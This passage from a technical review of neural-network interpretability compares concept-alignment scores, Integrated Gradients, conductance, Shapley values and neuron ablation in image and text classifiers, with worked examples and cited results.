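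Mu and Andreas (2020) asked in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* whether neurons with better descriptions are associated with better predictions. They extended Network Dissection to combine up to ten concepts with "and", "or" and "not". The original method labels one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, but the neuron turned out to respond to sports fields in general, except football fields. The longer description has an IoU of 0.17. Across the layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with ten.

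They then calculated how often the whole network correctly classifies the inputs on which each neuron is active. They did this for a scene classifier and for a language network that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

| | Scene images | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 trained on Places365 | Recurrent network trained on SNLI |
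| Layer | Last convolutional layer, 512 neurons | Last hidden layer, 1,024 neurons, minus those that are rarely active |
| When a neuron counts as active | Its top 0.5 percent of values | Any value above zero |
| Longest description | 10 concepts | 3 concepts |
| Correlation between IoU and accuracy | 0.31 | −0.60 |

A correlation of 0.31 means the overlap score accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in accuracy between neurons. In the language task it accounts for 36 percent, but the correlation is negative. Mu and Andreas attribute this difference to the concepts they searched for. The image concepts are things that annotators considered relevant to scenes. The language concepts are mostly single words and parts of speech, so a neuron that fits one of them well has probably learned a shortcut. For example, the word "sleeping" in the second sentence is a strong sign of a contradiction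 in this dataset, regardless of the first sentence. They conclude that interpretability can be associated with either good or bad performance, depending on the concepts.

The classifier's accuracy while a neuron is active doesn't measure that neuron's contribution, because accuracy depends on the whole network and on how easy the pictures are. Suppose a "bathtub" neuron has a weight of zero for every class, so it contributes nothing to any logit. It is active on pictures of bathrooms, and the classifier gets 95 percent of those right because other neurons respond to sinks and tiles. Another neuron might be active on dimly lit corridors, where the classifier is right only 40 percent of the time. That neuron could still add 3 points to the "corridor" logit on each picture and be the main reason accuracy isn't lower.

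Mu and Andreas could also have calculated contributions by multiplying each activation by its class weight, since both layers come just before the output. Later in the paper they use these weights to choose which neurons to target with misleading edits to the input. They also print overlap scores, weights and activations for a few neurons in the language task. One neuron, which responds when the two sentences share most of their words, has an IoU of 0.118. On an example where the network correctly predicts "implies", its activation is 19.13 and its weight for that class is 0.043, so it adds about 0.82 to the logit. Another neuron, whose function they call unclear, has an IoU of 0.586, about five times as high. On an example where the network correctly predicts "neither", it adds 31.62 × 0.016, or about 0.51, to that logit. Its largest effect is to lower the "contradiction" logit by about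 1.6. Two neurons are too few to generalize from, but the same multiplication for all of the thousand or so neurons would have given the missing comparison, at least for this network.

### Choosing neurons by contribution and naming them afterwards

Other researchers first find the neurons that contribute most to a prediction and then ask what those neurons respond to. Singla and Feizi (2022) do this in *Salient ImageNet* for the layer just before the final linear layer. They rank the neurons for each class by activation times weight, which is the same as IG from a zero baseline in this layer. People then look at the pictures that most activate a top-ranked neuron and judge whether its feature is core (part of the object) or spurious (something that only tends to appear with it). For example, fingers are a spurious feature for the class "band aid".

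This adds information about a neuron's role that an attribution lacks. However, the judgement is about how the feature relates to the class, not how well a concept label fits the neuron. A feature could be clearly spurious even if nobody can say whether the neuron responds to fingers, skin or hands.

*OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) selects neurons in the same layer by a stricter rule. It fixes the activations of a set of neurons and lets all the others take any value between 0 and 1. The set is sufficient if the predicted class always keeps the highest logit. Neurons are dropped from the set until it can't get any smaller and still be sufficient. The method uses IG only afterwards, to show which pixels activate the remaining neurons, and does not name them.

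Such a set can differ from a list of the neurons with the highest attributions. A neuron with an activation of 0 has an attribution of 0 from a zero baseline, but the set may have to include it because a higher activation would favour another class. The result also depends on the order in which the algorithm tests neurons for removal. A "wheel" neuron left out of the set for a picture of a car may still have a large contribution that other neurons can replace.

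Yamauchi and colleagues label the six neurons with the highest IG scores as a group. They generate a synthetic picture that activates all six as strongly as possible, then use CLIP to find phrases that match it. When they tested the synthetic pictures on the classifier, ResNet-50 assigned 92 percent of them to the class it had predicted for the original photograph. For a vision transformer, the figure was only 11 percent, but it rose to 99 percent when they first used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites the activations so that only a few values aren't zero. The synthetic pictures therefore preserve what the classifier needs to recognise the class, although they may also activate neurons outside the chosen group.

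The evidence for the phrases is weaker. The study turned the phrases into pictures with an image generator and used the classifier's features to measure how similar these were to the synthetic pictures. For ResNet-50, the similarity was 0.638 for the study's phrases, 0.603 for phrases from an older method that describes the whole photograph, and 0.587 for phrases drawn at random from the list of candidates. The differences are small, and using the study's synthetic pictures as the standard favours its method. Random phrases may score so well because language models write the list when prompted with the class name, so most phrases are plausible for some predicted class whatever the neurons respond to.

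*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) notes that setting neurons to zero identifies which ones a model relies on but doesn't test whether their descriptions are accurate.

### Contributions of directions instead of neurons

In *Decompose the model*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2024) measured the contributions of directions in activation space. At each position in an image, the activations of all the channels in a layer of ResNet-50 form a vector. They took one such vector from each of 50,000 ImageNet images, clustered them and used the cluster centres as concept vectors. They approximated a layer's activations by a weighted sum of these concept vectors.

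The method, Generalized Integrated Gradients, applies IG to the weights in this sum, with a baseline of zero. The output can be a class probability or the strength of a concept vector in a later layer. Because the sum only approximates the real activations, the attributions divide the output for the approximated activations, which may differ from the output for the real ones.

The researchers named each concept vector by looking at the pictures closest to it. One vector that contributes to the class "junco", a small bird, has a girl's head as its most representative picture. They called it "round head" after looking at the ten closest examples. The name is sensible, but they didn't score how well it fits. They tested the attributions between layers by removing and adding concept vectors in order of importance. On 20 random images, this changed the target vector in the later layer much faster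 than a random order did. But a random order is a low standard, and a comparison with activation alone would have been more informative.

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, make a plot similar to the missing one, but they compare contributions with similarity to another network instead of a concept score. For each class, they divide a network's activations into ten concepts and apply IG to them, a method that Fel and colleagues call concept IG. They then check how well a second network's activations predict the strength of each concept on the same image patches. A correlation near 1 between predicted and actual strength means that both networks have the concept.

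They did this for four pairs of networks. Most concepts had a similarity above 0.6. In the comparison between two ResNets, many of the concepts that only one network had were unimportant to that network. But there were exceptions, such as a concept in ResNet-50 that responds to hands lifting a barbell, which was important for the class "barbell" and had no good equivalent in a small vision transformer.

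They also replaced each concept's values with the second network's predictions. This had no effect on the logits for unimportant concepts, even when the predictions were poor, but for important concepts, worse predictions changed the logits more. This supports concept IG as a measure of contribution, but it doesn't test the concept labels, because two networks can share a direction that has no simple name.

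### Combining concept alignment with Integrated Gradients

Of these methods, *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) is the closest to a side-by-side comparison, because it computes a concept score and an IG attribution for every activation map in a layer. It starts with example pictures of a concept, such as "striped", and a set of random pictures. For each map, it subtracts the average activation on the random pictures from the average on the examples. The difference shows how closely the map is aligned with the concept. *Visual-TCAV* then applies IG to the maps, with a baseline of zero, a straight path, 300 steps and the class logit as the output.

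They multiply each map's attribution by its alignment rather than correlating the two numbers, keep the parts of the picture where the network detects the concept, and add up the results. The total is the concept's attribution to the class. In one example, a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the "dalmatian" logit.

A concept's total attribution can't show whether aligned maps contribute more than others. Suppose a layer has two maps, with alignments of 1.0 and 0.5, and the concept covers the whole picture. If their attributions are 0.2 and 0.6, the concept's attribution is 1.0 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. It is also 0.5 if the attributions are 0.4 and 0.2, even though the better-aligned map now contributes more than the other map instead of less. De Santis and colleagues also discard negative attributions, so a map that is closely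 aligned with the concept but lowers the logit is left out of the result.

They applied the method to ResNet50V2, InceptionV3 and VGG16, and averaged the results over 200 pictures per class. Concepts usually had their highest attribution in the last layer, but "dimples" and "spherical" sometimes contributed more to "golf ball" in earlier layers. A comparison limited to the last layer could therefore underestimate the contribution of some concepts.

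The method was tested on five small networks trained on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. In four of the training sets, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the pictures had a coloured tag with the letter C, T or Z that matched the class. Each network then classified pictures with the wrong tags. If its accuracy stayed high, it was relying on the object, and if its accuracy fell, it was relying on the tag.

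The attributions mostly followed this pattern. As the share of training pictures with tags rose, accuracy on wrongly tagged zebras and the attribution of "zebra" both fell, while the attribution of the C tag rose. TCAV, an older method that uses only the sign of a concept's effect, gave high scores to both objects and tags for the networks trained with tags. The network trained only on tagged pictures classified anything without a C or a T as a zebra and did not use the Z tag, whose attribution was close to zero. A concept can therefore be present in every picture of a class without contributing to that class. De Santis and colleagues present these results in charts without a correlation coefficient, and the results are about whole concepts rather than single neurons.

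### What can distort a comparison

A correlation across all the neurons in a layer would show whether a high concept score makes a large contribution more likely. Studying only the neurons with the highest attributions can't show this. If 90 percent of them had sensible labels, that would mean little unless the percentage were lower in the rest of the layer. Kim and colleagues select for contribution even earlier, when they sample a position from each image with a probability proportional to its contribution to the logit. This keeps backgrounds from dominating the concepts, but it also means the concepts can't represent everything the layer responds to.

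Keeping only neurons that are high on either measure can create a negative correlation between the two. Suppose 10 of 100 neurons have a high concept score, 10 have a high attribution, and the two measures are unrelated, so one neuron is high on both. If a study keeps only the 19 neurons with at least one high value, one of the ten with a high concept score has a high attribution, compared with all nine of the others.

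Differences in activation can have the opposite effect, making class selectivity correlate with contribution even when the weights are equal. Suppose four neurons each have a weight of 0.1 for "car", and average activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on cars and 0.5 on everything else. Their contributions to "car" are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and their class selectivity is 0.33, 0.60, 0.71 and 0.78. The correlation between the two is about 0.95. Comparing equally active neurons, as in the attribution check, avoids this.

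Ranking neurons by plain gradients causes a different problem, because the ranking depends partly on the scale of each neuron's activations. If a neuron's activations double and its outgoing weights halve, its IoU and its contribution stay the same, but its gradient halves.

Averaging over classes can hide contributions. If a "stripes" neuron adds 2 to the "zebra" logit and subtracts 2 from the "horse" logit, its average over the two classes is zero. *Choose Your Neuron* (2018) measured the gradients of neurons in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 for 10,000 pictures of animals. The gradients were quite consistent between pictures of the same class but correlated poorly between classes, so a single importance score per neuron would mix very different values. Xuanyuan and colleagues avoid the cancellation by using the variance of the contributions instead of their average, but the variance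 can't show which class a neuron supports.

The hardest distortion to remove comes from concepts that nearly always appear with the same class. Most pictures with wheels show vehicles, so a neuron that responds to anything the network classifies as a car could get a good score for "wheel". *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) found signs of this using adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to make a classifier predict the wrong class. Neurons with a consistent high-level meaning tended to respond to the class the network predicted, even when the picture showed something else. Such a "wheel" neuron might be active on an altered picture of a dog that the network misclassifies as a car. Its label would be wrong even though it had both a high concept score and a high attribution for "car".

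Pictures that separate the concept from the class can show whether a neuron responds to the class instead of the concept, as the wrong tags did for De Santis and colleagues. For "wheel", a researcher could use photographs of cars with their wheels hidden and photographs of wheels alone. A neuron that is active on the first set and inactive on the second responds to cars rather than wheels.

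## Removing neurons to test concept scores and attributions

If a classifier relies on its "wheel" neuron to recognise cars, removing that neuron should make it worse at recognising them. In this kind of test, called ablation, researchers usually set the neuron's activation to zero on every picture, leave the rest of the network as it is, and measure what changes. Ablation can test concept scores by showing whether high-scoring neurons matter more than others, and it can test IG by showing whether the neurons with the largest attributions are the ones whose removal changes the prediction.

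### Selective neurons and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues removed neurons from trained networks and compared the resulting loss of accuracy with each neuron's class selectivity. They found that highly selective neurons were no more important to overall accuracy than unselective ones, and possibly less important. They warned that studying a network through its most selective neurons may be misleading.

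However, overall accuracy barely changes when a classifier with hundreds of classes gets much worse at one of them. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the test and measured accuracy for each class separately. They trained AlexNet on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing a neuron that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for "youth hostel" and by 15 points for "bedroom". A 23-point loss in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing that neuron alone lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class.

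They also found a "wheel" neuron in a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet. When they removed it, the three classes that lost the most accuracy were all objects with wheels as an important part.

Removing a more selective neuron did less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the worst-affected class, so the two studies' results are compatible. A neuron's best IoU score also predicted damage to the worst-affected class, but less well than selectivity did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that neurons aligned with a concept contribute to many classes. For example, a neuron that detects beds might contribute to bedrooms, hostels and hotel rooms.

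Among 365 classes, the worst-affected one will show some damage by chance. For comparison, the study also removed random directions in activation space. This harmed the worst-affected class less than removing single neurons did, so chance can't explain the whole effect.

A further test measured how well a neuron's scores predict which class will be harmed most by removing it. A simple model learned from the neurons of three networks and made predictions for the neurons of two others. It named the right class 38.7 percent of the time from IoU scores and 38.1 percent of the time from class selectivity. Random guessing among 365 classes would be right 0.3 percent of the time, although always guessing the most commonly harmed class would do better. Concept scores carry some information about a neuron's role, but they have no real advantage over class selectivity here, because the difference is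 only three of the 512 neurons tested (256 in each network).

### Whether a network needs selective neurons

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, object that the other weights in a trained network have adapted to the neuron's presence. Removing the neuron shows how well that network performs without it, but not whether the network needed to learn such a neuron. In earlier work, they tested this by training networks with a penalty on class selectivity. Those networks performed about as well as ordinary ones and sometimes better. In a follow-up, lower selectivity also made networks more robust to naturally occurring damage to the images. They conclude that the selectivity of single neurons may be a misleading guide to how networks function.

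This is a strong argument against assuming that networks work because they contain selective neurons. It is a weaker argument against the attribution check, which tests a classifier that already exists. A network trained with the penalty may spread its information about wheels over fifty neurons, while a network trained without it may depend heavily on one.

Leavitt and Morcos also point out that results for single neurons may not carry over to groups. They cite Amjad and colleagues, who confirmed that selectivity doesn't predict the damage from removing one neuron but found that selectivity was mildly beneficial when they removed several together. They also discuss the well-known "sentiment neuron" in a language network, which tracks whether a review is positive or negative. Removing it barely affected how well the network classified sentiment, so even a neuron that detects a concept very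 well may not be the only part of the network that detects it.

### Ten neurons with the same selectivity

Selectivity also fails as a guide to importance when all the neurons have nearly the same score. In the master's thesis *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) examined ten neurons in a version of CLIP with a convolutional image network. Their labels include "fire", "sailboat", "puppies" and "Arabic alphabet". The selectivity score compares a neuron's activations on pictures with and without the concept, on a scale where 0.5 means no difference and 1 means perfect separation. All ten neurons scored between 0.999 and 1.000, with a standard deviation of about 0.00023.

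Bocini then set each neuron's activation map to zero, and separately doubled it, on pictures of the neuron's concept. This version of CLIP represents a picture as an embedding, a list of 640 numbers. The causal score is based on how far the embedding moves relative to its length, averaged over the two interventions. It ranged from 0.084 for "mushrooms" to 0.310 for "fashion model", so neurons with nearly identical selectivity differed almost fourfold in their effect on the output.

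The size of the shift doesn't show whether the shift matters for a class, because size ignores direction. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers and the "car" score equals the first. Removing neuron A lowers the first number by 1, and removing neuron B lowers the second by 3. Removing B shifts the embedding three times as far as removing A but doesn't change the "car" score.

The thesis's overall rating, InterpScore, is the plain average of selectivity, causal impact, robustness to altered images, and how often people recognise the concept in pictures that activate the neuron. Causal impact and InterpScore are almost uncorrelated across the ten neurons in the published results. The "fashion model" neuron has the largest causal impact but the third-lowest InterpScore, because its activation changes a lot when the pictures are altered and people often don't recognise the concept. Averaging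 is reasonable for a general rating of interpretability, but the causal score alone is better for judging whether a neuron matters. Ten hand-picked neurons are too few to establish how selectivity and causal impact are related across the layer's 2,560 neurons.

### Large weights

Another possible shortcut is to use large weights to identify the important parts of a network. Zhou and colleagues found some support for this at the level of whole neurons. The sum of the absolute values of a neuron's weights predicted how much accuracy fell when the neuron was removed, both overall and in the worst-affected class.

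In July 2026, Chen, Yin and colleagues reported a much weaker relationship in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, but their "neuron" is a single weight, or one connection between two units. They ranked the weights by absolute value and by how much accuracy fell when they set each one to zero. At most about 25 percent of the top tenth by size were also in the top tenth by effect. Two unrelated rankings would share 10 percent, so a weight's size is informative about its effect but far from sufficient to predict it.

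Chen and colleagues also removed groups of weights and retrained the remaining weights for 20 epochs, or passes through the training pictures. The networks could compensate for losing most groups, but not for losing the largest tenth of the weights. When the researchers divided that tenth more finely, they found that the lasting damage in two ResNets came from removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1 percent.

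They caution that the effect of removing a single weight from a large network is close to noise, and they report no measure of variance. Removing a tenth of all weights may also do lasting damage because the network has less capacity to learn. In any case, a "wheel" neuron has hundreds or thousands of incoming weights, and we can infer little about the neuron as a whole from knowing that few of them matter individually.

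### Conductance compared with removal

The most direct test of IG against ablation is in the paper that introduced conductance, the total IG that flows through a neuron. Dhamdhere and colleagues used 100 ImageNet pictures and GoogLeNet, in which they studied 5,484 neurons. For each picture, they selected the ten neurons with the highest conductance, removed them one at a time, and recorded how far the logit of the predicted class fell. They repeated the test with three other measures and with a network that classifies the sentiment of texts. These are the correlations between each measure and the fall in the output:

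| Measure | Image classifier | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Concept scores are based on activations, so the figure for activation is the most important one for them. Among the ten most active neurons, a neuron's activation barely predicted how much the logit would fall without it. Conductance was a far better predictor, and activation times gradient was better still.

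Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that the test favours activation times gradient, because removing one neuron at a time is much like computing a gradient with a large step. They still consider it a fair way to separate conductance and activation times gradient from activation and internal influence.

The image test also evaluated each measure only on its own ten top-scoring neurons, so it misses important neurons that a measure wrongly scores low. Activation times gradient gives a saturated neuron a score of zero, so that neuron is never among the ten removed. Even if removing it would lower the logit by 5 points, the correlation of 0.92 would not change. A fairer test would remove the same neurons for every measure, including some outside every top ten.

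A second experiment removed neurons cumulatively until the predicted class changed. With conductance, this took 3.7 neurons on average and 16 at most, and only three of the 100 pictures needed more than ten. With internal influence, removing the top ten neurons changed the prediction for only five pictures. This is good evidence that conductance finds neurons the classifier depends on, but the paper gives no such count for activation times gradient, so the experiment doesn't show that conductance finds them better than that method does.

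### Why attributions and removal can disagree

IG and ablation can give different results even when both calculations are correct. Suppose two neurons respond to wheels, and either one is enough to bring the output to its maximum:

F = min(a₁ + a₂, 1)

Both activations are 1 on the picture and 0 at the baseline. If we remove only the first neuron, the output is min(0 + 1, 1), which is still 1. The same is true if we remove only the second. If we remove both, the output falls from 1 to 0.

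IG raises the two activations together. The output rises until each activation reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1, so the gradient for each neuron is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. Each neuron therefore has an attribution of 0.5. Someone who used single ablations as the standard would call both attributions wrong, even though the two neurons together produce the entire output.

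The opposite happens if the output needs both neurons, as in F = a₁ × a₂. Removing either neuron lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the two losses add up to 2, although the output was only 1. IG again divides the output equally between the neurons.

| | Either neuron is enough: min(a₁ + a₂, 1) | Both are needed: a₁ × a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing one neuron | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 |
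| IG for each neuron | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Activation times gradient for each neuron | 0 | 1 |

In both cases, activation times gradient equals the drop in output from removing one neuron. That drop is an integrated gradient along a path where the neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual value while the others stay at theirs. Activation times gradient estimates the drop from the slope at the end of that path, which is accurate if the output changes almost linearly along it. IG for a whole layer moves all the neurons together, so it uses gradients from states where the other neurons are also partly switched off.

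When a neuron saturates on its own, as in the toy network min(y, 1), the drop in output from removing it matches IG rather than the plain gradient. Ablation agrees with the plain gradient when the output is nearly linear in that neuron's activation and the gradient differs from IG because of the neuron's interaction with others.

How often neurons can replace each other depends partly on training. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with dropout in the last convolutional layer, which switches off a random half of the neurons at each training step. Overall accuracy was only 2 percent lower than without dropout, but removing a single neuron after training reduced accuracy on any class much less. The layer also had far fewer neurons that passed Network Dissection's test. The layer still held the information about each class but spread it over more neurons, and single ablations are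 least informative in such cases.

### Shapley values

Neuron Shapley, a method by Ghorbani and Zou (2020), deals with redundancy by considering many combinations of neurons. To calculate the Shapley values, we start with every neuron removed, put them back one at a time in a random order, and record how much each one adds. A neuron's score is the average amount it adds over all possible orders.

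In the example with min(a₁ + a₂, 1), the first neuron restored adds 1 and the second adds nothing. Each neuron comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5, the same as its IG attribution. When the output requires both neurons, only the second one restored adds anything, and both Shapley values are again 0.5.

Shapley values and IG don't always agree. If the second neuron's activation is 0.5 instead of 1, the output min(a₁ + a₂, 1) is still 1. Restoring the first neuron adds 1 if it comes back before the second and 0.5 if it comes back after, so its Shapley value is 0.75, and the second neuron's is 0.25. With IG, the output reaches its maximum two thirds of the way along the path, so the attributions are 0.67 and 0.33. The results differ because Shapley values use only states in which each neuron is fully present or fully absent, while IG uses states in which all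 of them are partly present. Both methods' attributions add up to the whole output, so the total doesn't show which division is better.

Shapley values are easier to relate to ablation because every step adds or removes a neuron. But 500 neurons have more than 10¹⁵⁰ possible combinations, so researchers can only estimate the values from a sample. IG needs perhaps 50 or 100 passes through the network for each picture.

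With either method, a neuron's share shrinks as the number of neurons that can replace it grows. If ten identical "wheel" neurons could each bring the output to 1, each would get 0.1, even though the output would stay at 1 until all ten were removed and then fall to 0.

### Removing groups of neurons

Because neurons can be redundant, removing a group often gives a clearer result than removing a single neuron. Zhou and colleagues removed neurons from AlexNet's last convolutional layer one at a time, always choosing the neuron whose removal most reduced accuracy for a given class. Averaged over all classes, accuracy fell by 28 percent after five neurons were removed and by more than 40 percent after ten. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference.

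Cao and colleagues test attributions for groups of up to 50 neurons in NeurFlow, their method for tracing links between neurons with IG. The target is usually another neuron rather than a class. They define the target neuron's concept as the 50 image patches that activate it most. They then remove neurons from the previous layer and count how many of the original patches are still among the top 50.

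For single neurons, the correlation between the absolute IG score and this change was above 0.6 in every layer they tested and almost perfect in some layers of ResNet-50. It was weaker for larger groups of neurons. On average, IG did better than plain gradients and several other attribution methods, and about as well as Gradient SHAP, which combines IG-style gradients with Shapley values.

However, counting patches can miss a large effect. If removing a neuron halves the target's activation on every patch, their ranking doesn't change and all 50 stay in the top 50. The removed neuron would have a large IG score but appear to have no effect. For larger groups, the study adds up the absolute values of the scores, so a neuron that contributes +2 and one that contributes −2 count as 4, although removing both might change nothing. This could be one reason the correlation is lower for groups.

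Cao and colleagues also tested how removing neurons affects accuracy on particular classes. Starting from a class logit, they used IG to choose up to 16 important neurons for each target neuron. When they removed the chosen neurons in one late layer of GoogLeNet, accuracy on the classes in question fell to nearly zero, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. In another experiment, they kept only the chosen neurons, and accuracy fell much less than when they kept only random ones. But random neurons are an easy comparison, because many of them are barely active on pictures of the class. Comparing against the most active neurons would have been a harder test.

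In one of their examples, some pictures that ResNet-50 wrongly classified as "bee" strongly activated a group of neurons associated with pink petals and another associated with green backgrounds. Removing either group changed the prediction from "bee" to another class, while removing random neurons had a negligible effect. The researchers then looked for the pictures whose "bee" logit fell most without each group and found that these did contain petals or green backgrounds. This last step is worth copying because it tests whether the group matters most when its supposed concept is present.

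### Paths through a vision transformer

Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and process them in a series of similar layers, without convolutions. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched for the path of neurons, one per layer, that together most influence the prediction. They built the path from the first layer to the last, adding at each layer the neuron that gave the whole path the highest score.

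The score is based on IG, with all the neurons in the path rising together from zero to their actual values while the rest of the network behaves normally. The published formula multiplies each neuron's activation by the sum of the gradients of all the neurons in the path. Adding up each neuron's own integrated gradient instead would, by completeness, give the drop in output from removing the whole path. Suppose the output is F = 2a₁, with a₁ = 1, and the path includes a second neuron that has an activation of 3 but no effect on the output. The output rises from 0 to 2, but the formula gives (1 + 3) × (2 + 0) = 8. The score can still be useful for ranking paths, but it doesn't divide the output among the neurons, and it can be higher because a neuron is active even if that neuron has no effect.

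The ablation results don't depend on the score being complete. Wang and colleagues chose a path of neurons for each picture, set those neurons to zero and measured the change in accuracy. In a separate test, they doubled the activations. They compared their method with choosing the most active neuron in each layer and with Influence Pattern, an earlier IG-based method that doesn't assess the neurons jointly. The first three models below had supervised training, while MAE-B-16 first learned to fill in missing parts of images.

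| Model | Removed: most active neurons | Removed: Influence Pattern | Removed: joint path | Doubled: joint path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | +0.07% | −0.50% | −2.40% | +2.04% |
| ViT-B-32 | −0.15% | −1.24% | −3.81% | +3.06% |
| ViT-L-32 | +0.16% | −1.41% | −5.28% | +5.02% |
| MAE-B-16 | −2.80% | −15.67% | −26.50% | +7.28% |

Removing the most active neurons had almost no effect in the three supervised models, which agrees with the low correlation for activation in GoogLeNet. Removing jointly chosen neurons caused the largest loss of accuracy in every model. In MAE-B-16, accuracy fell by more than a quarter after 12 neurons were removed, one from each layer.

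The method uses the correct label to choose which neurons to double for each picture. That label wouldn't be available for a new photograph, so the gains from doubling don't mean that the method improves the classifier. The study supports IG as a way to find influential neurons, but it doesn't test what those neurons respond to, because it doesn't give them concept labels or scores.

### What to put in the neuron's place

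Zhou and colleagues removed a neuron by zero ablation, setting its weights and constant to zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues also used zero ablation, but they set the constant to minus infinity, which makes the neuron's sum negative, so its activation is zero after the ReLU.

Zero is a natural replacement value for a neuron that is often inactive, because the later layers were trained on many pictures where its activation was zero. If a neuron is active on nearly every picture, setting it to zero gives the later layers activations unlike those in training, and the prediction may change for that reason rather than because a concept is missing. Benchmarks that remove pixels from images have a similar problem.

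Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average over many pictures. Suppose a neuron just before the final linear layer has an activation of 4.0 on a photograph of a car, an average of 3.0 over all pictures, and a weight of 0.5 for "car". Zero ablation lowers the "car" logit by 2.0 and mean ablation lowers it by 0.5. Zero ablation has the larger effect because it also removes the 1.5 that the neuron adds to the logit on average, whereas mean ablation removes only the effect of the neuron's above-average activation on this photograph.

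An average may be a value that the neuron never takes. Resampled ablation avoids this by replacing the neuron's activation with its activation on another picture chosen at random, and averaging the results over many swaps. In the final linear layer, resampling gives the same average loss as mean ablation, but the two can differ in earlier layers. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 on half of the sampled pictures and 6 on the other half, and a later neuron computes max(a − 4, 0). On another picture, where the activation is 5, the later neuron outputs 1. Mean ablation replaces 5 with 3, and the output falls to 0. Resampling gives outputs of 0 and 2 equally often, for an average of 1, so the average loss is zero even though every swap changes the output. It therefore helps to report the spread of the changes as well as their average.

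A weakness of resampling is that it can combine activations that are realistic individually but not together. For example, a "wheel" neuron might be given its activation from a photograph of a bicycle while the other neurons are responding to a kitchen.

Ablation's replacement value corresponds to the baseline in IG, so a comparison of the two methods should use the same value for both. In the final linear layer, they then give the same result for any logit. If IG starts from a black image while ablation sets neurons to zero, the results can differ even in that layer.

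### Choosing an output to measure

Ablation results also depend on what the researcher measures. If the "car" logit is 12 and the "truck" logit is 6, removing a neuron that adds 5 points to "car" alone would lower the "car" logit to 7 but could leave the predicted class, and therefore accuracy, unchanged. On a picture where "car" leads by only 0.1, removing a minor neuron could change the class. Researchers should therefore compare attributions for a logit with changes in the same logit, averaged over the same pictures.

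Leavitt and Morcos describe how to turn a vague claim about selective neurons into one that an experiment could refute. If a network needs curve-selective neurons, removing them should reduce accuracy on round objects, and the drop should be larger for more selective neurons. If the network instead relies on a representation of curves spread across many neurons, removing the corresponding direction in activation space should reduce that accuracy more than removing any single neuron.

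For wheels, the researcher would remove the neurons labelled "wheel" one at a time, then all together, and then remove the direction that best separates pictures with wheels from pictures without them. Each loss would be compared with the loss from removing matched neurons, as in the attribution check. A good test would also include classes without wheels. If the "zebra" logit on pictures of zebras falls as much as the "car" logit on pictures of cars, the removal has probably damaged the layer in general rather than taken away information about wheels.

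## What theory allows an attribution to prove

Ablation alone can't settle which attribution method is right, because redundant neurons and unnatural activations can make its results differ even from those of a correct attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues likewise could not think of a test for pixel attributions that would distinguish a flawed method from a misbehaving model or an unnatural picture. They therefore justified IG with axioms, which are properties that any good attribution method should have.

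### The axioms

A variable in this table can be a pixel or, if the layers before it are left out, a hidden neuron.

| Axiom | Requirement | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Attributions add up to the output minus the output at the baseline | The whole change in the "car" logit is accounted for |
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and baseline differ in one variable and the outputs differ, that variable has a nonzero attribution | Saturation can't hide the only variable that changed |
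| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A variable that never affects the output has an attribution of zero | A "wheel" neuron with no influence on "car" gets no credit |
| Linearity | Attributions for a weighted sum of outputs are the same weighted sum of the separate attributions | Attributions for "car" minus "truck" are the difference between the two sets |
| Implementation invariance | Networks with the same output for every input have the same attributions | The way a network computes a function doesn't matter |
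| Symmetry | Interchangeable variables with equal values and equal baselines have equal attributions | Two duplicate "wheel" neurons get equal credit |

Implementation invariance means less for hidden neurons than for pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks that compute the same function:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

With inputs of 3 and 1 and a baseline of zero, IG gives the inputs 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. But the first hidden neuron has an activation of 3 in f and 2 in g. A straight path in activation space gives it 1.5 in f and 2 in g. Two classifiers that agree on every picture can therefore have "wheel" neurons with different attributions, and the attribution check only tests the network to which a researcher applies it. (Conductance gives 1.5 in both networks, because each hidden neuron here depends on a single input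 and has the same attribution as that input.)

### One total, many ways to divide it

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided. The product from the ablation examples, F = a₁ × a₂, illustrates this when both activations are 1 and the baseline is 0.

On the straight path, the two activations rise together. The gradient for each neuron is the other neuron's activation, which averages 0.5 along the way, so each neuron gets an attribution of 0.5. If a₁ rises first instead, its gradient is 0 because a₂ is still 0, so a₁ gets no attribution. Then a₂ rises while a₁ is at 1, so a₂ gets the whole output.

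| Path | Attribution of a₁ | Attribution of a₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
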